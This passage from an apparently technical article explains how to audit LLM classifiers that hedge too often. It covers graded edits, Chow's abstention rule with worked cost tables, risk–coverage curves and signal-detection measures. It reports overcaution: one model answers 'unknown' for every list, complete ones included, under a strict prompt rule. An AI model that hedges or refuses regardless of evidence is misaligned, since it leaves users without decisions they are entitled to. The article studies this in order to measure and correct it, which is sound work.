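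The paired items from Min and colleagues support a similar conclusion. Their published rates imply that Qwen answered "unknown" to both members of a pair 13% of the time with the rule alone and 30% of the time with the default added. The share of pairs with both labels right fell from 60.0% to 56.6%. Most of the new "unknown" answers therefore did not depend on the one detail that should have decided the label.

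In their test on real conference proceedings, Qwen, when given the rule, answered "unknown" for every list, whether it was partial, complete for too narrow a scope, or fully complete. Anyone who tested it only on inadequate lists would have given it a perfect score. Yet Qwen was able to certify complete lists, and did so for 88.7% of them when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Haiku did the opposite under the same rule, certifying 99.2% of the complete lists but also 97% of the partial ones.

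For clinical trials, a series of graded edits would be more informative than a single edit. An auditor could take a report that says only "randomised" and produce versions that add "by computer", then "from a computer-generated list", then the block size and the person who held the list. The auditor also needs a control version that adds an irrelevant sentence of the same length, since any edit might change the label. The version at which the label changes shows how much detail the classifier requires. The auditor then has to compare that with the written criteria, because a classifier can respond correctly to added detail and still require more than the criteria do.

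Some details missing from the model's input are in the original document. For the blood-pressure trial, the obvious edit would be to restore the flow diagram to the text.

### When a hedge is worth its cost

Whether a hedge counts as caution depends on the penalty for errors. The standard result is Chow's rule, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces to a 1957 paper by Chow. If abstaining carries a fixed penalty, the best policy is to give the most likely label when its probability is high enough and abstain otherwise. According to *Odds Law* (2026), a classifier should commit to a label when the probability of being right exceeds 1 − (penalty for abstaining)/(penalty for an error).

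Suppose the loss is 5 for wrongly clearing an item, 1 for wrongly condemning it, and 0.5 for hedging. If p is the probability that the item has a fault, the expected loss is 5p for clearing, 1 − p for condemning, and always 0.5 for hedging.

| Probability of a fault | Clear | Hedge | Condemn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 3.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

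Clearing has a lower expected loss than hedging when 5p < 0.5, or p is below 10%. Condemning has a lower expected loss than hedging when 1 − p < 0.5, or p is above 50%. The classifier should hedge only between those two points. A hedge at 30% is caution, while a hedge at 3% comes from a misplaced threshold or a badly calibrated probability.

The range depends heavily on the penalty for a hedge. If a person can easily resolve an unclear item, so that the penalty is only 0.2, the classifier should hedge when the chance of a fault is between 4% and 80%. If the penalty is more than about 0.83, it should never hedge, because clearing items below a 17% chance of a fault and condemning those above it never has a higher expected penalty. Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, proves a related result for learning problems with two answers and a single penalty for errors. A correct answer scores 1,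 an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of t. Abstaining brings no gain until t exceeds one half. The intuition is that the more likely of two answers is right at least half of the time.

Prompt B is much more accurate than prompt A, but with these penalties it does only slightly better. On the 150 trials that the reviewers rated low or high, prompt A's 62 hedges, two wrong condemnations and one wrong clearance add up to a penalty of 31 + 2 + 5 = 38. Prompt B's 28 hedges, one wrong condemnation and four wrong clearances add up to 14 + 1 + 20 = 35. Prompt B also cleared 18 of the trials that the reviewers rated unclear, while prompt A cleared five. If the penalty for each of those clearances is more than about 0.23, prompt A has the lower total.

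Chow's rule doesn't cover trials whose reports omit the method, because it treats a hedged label as a choice made under doubt, never as the correct answer. That suits a citation checker's UNCERTAIN label, since every reference is either real or fabricated, but not an "unclear" that means "the report doesn't say". Suppose that 92% of trials described only as "randomised" used a sound method. The probability of a fault is then 8%, and Chow's rule would clear all of them, but the Cochrane criteria would rate them unclear. Greater certainty that the report omits the method makes this kind of "unclear" more appropriate, while Chow's rule reserves hedging for uncertainty about the trial itself.

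The practical solution is to ask the classifier separately whether the document reports the detail and how likely a fault is. An auditor can check the first answer against the text and apply Chow's rule to the second. In *LLMpedia* (2026), the fact-checking label "insufficient" refers only to missing information. The prompt reserves it for claims that the evidence doesn't address, or addresses only in part, and tells the judge not to treat missing evidence as refutation. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same distinction within a model's written reasoning. An LLM classifier, which reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87, marks sentences that name something missing but not sentences that express general uncertainty. An auditor could use a similar classifier to sort the reasons a model gives for "unclear".

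### Risk and coverage

A risk–coverage curve shows how much a classifier reduces its error rate by hedging on uncertain items. It plots risk, the error rate among items given a definite label, against coverage, the share of items given one. The auditor ranks the items by confidence and measures risk as coverage extends from the most confident items to the least. If more confident labels are more often correct, risk starts low and rises. A lower curve is better, and the area under it summarises risk across all coverage levels.

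A single prompt that generates labels gives only one pair of coverage and risk values. Prompt A commits to a label on 95 of the 200 trials and gets ten wrong, so its coverage is 47.5% and its risk is 10.5%. Prompt B's coverage is 71% and its risk is 17.6%. Neither prompt is better on both measures, so these figures can't rank them. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing methods at matched coverage, which here means tightening prompt B's cut-off until it also commits on 95 trials.

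The two meanings of "unclear" also affect these risks, because most of the errors are trials with an "unclear" gold label, on which any commitment counts as wrong. Without those trials, prompt A covers 59% at a risk of 3.4%, and prompt B covers 81% at a risk of 4.1%. By this measure, most of prompt A's extra hedging did very little to reduce risk.

The curve is only as reliable as the confidence scores behind it. In the study by Rayeed and colleagues, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.87 on pages that named the disease, but only 0.59 to 0.72 on pages that named its category. The models' confidence was therefore least helpful when the evidence was vague, which is when a classifier most needs to hedge selectively.

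### Limits of d′ and c

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the evidence varies equally for deserving and undeserving items. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) over many thresholds tests this assumption. Equal variances give a straight line with a slope of 1, and a slope below 1 means that the evidence varies more for deserving items. In 168,000 trials with three models, Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 on factual questions.

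Unequal variances could change the conclusion about the invented example. If the true slope were 0.6, a pure threshold shift along the line through prompt A's result would give H = 0.76 and a measured d′ of 1.31 at prompt B's false-alarm rate. Prompt B's actual values are 0.83 and 1.57, so the improvement would be real, at about eight trials. If the slope were 0.9, both prompts would lie on the same line, and a threshold shift alone would explain the difference. Two points aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, which is a good reason to run the sweep whenever label probabilities are available.

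The same experiment shows why temperature is a poor way to move the threshold. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion shifted as expected, but the AUC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15, and accuracy fell, from 59.2% to 33.6% for the base version of Llama 3. Temperature changes which answer the model gives as well as its confidence in it, so the items at one temperature aren't really the same as those at another. Prompts intended to make the models conservative moved c by at most 0.11 and also lowered a version of d′ by 0.11 to 0.25. Telling a classifier to be careful can therefore make it worse with little change in its threshold.

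Merging three labels into two loses information. In the invented example, c describes only the boundary between "low" and the rest. If "high" counts as positive instead, c is 0.99 under prompt A and 0.97 under prompt B, so the boundary between "high" and the rest barely moved. Merging also treats clearing a trial with an incomplete report as being as serious as clearing one with a known fault. Of prompt B's 22 false alarms, 18 are the milder error, an incomplete report.

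An earlier alternative does not assume normal distributions. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) studied LLMs that mark other models' answers to quiz questions. They assume that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise says "correct" with probability P₊, which they call leniency bias. GPT-4 had a P_c of 0.87 and a P₊ of 0.69, while Llama 2 70B had 0.66 and 0.99. Under these assumptions, P_c = H − FA and P₊ = FA/(1 − H + FA). Prompt A then has a P_c of 0.51 and a P₊ of 0.15, and prompt B has 0.56 and 0.62. Most of the change is again in leniency, but ability rises slightly by this measure and falls slightly by d′. Differences this small depend on the model of guessing the auditor chooses.

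### Matching results to causes

Several of these patterns can occur together, so the remedies may need to be combined.

| Pattern in the results | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one sentence raises H and FA together, with d′ about the same | A strict rule or fallback instruction in the prompt | Reword or delete it, or choose a cut-off on the label probabilities |
| c stays high under every wording, with a reasonable d′ | The model's own threshold | Set the cut-off outside the model |
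| Caution shrinks or reverses when the question is reversed | A preference for answering "no" | Average the two wordings, or use neutral answer options with randomised letters |
| Label shares differ from the gold shares, but c is near zero | An uneven base rate combined with limited discriminability | Apply a base-rate correction, and don't rewrite the prompt to fix it |
| d′ is low and no cut-off in the sweep does well | Missing input or a model that can't make the distinction | Restore the missing text, or use a better model |
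| "Unclear" changes to "low" when the missing detail is added | Justified caution about an incomplete document | Keep the label, and look for the detail in protocols, registries or diagrams |
| "Unclear" remains after the detail is added | A hedge that doesn't depend on that evidence | Narrow the definition of "unclear", then repeat the edit |
| Blind adjudicators reject many disputed gold labels but few agreed ones | Lenient or noisy gold labels | Correct the gold labels and recalculate d′ and c |
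| Hedged items have fault probabilities inside the range set by the costs | Genuine caution | Leave the threshold alone |
| Hedged items mostly fall outside that range | A misplaced threshold or poorly calibrated probabilities | Check calibration first, then move the threshold |
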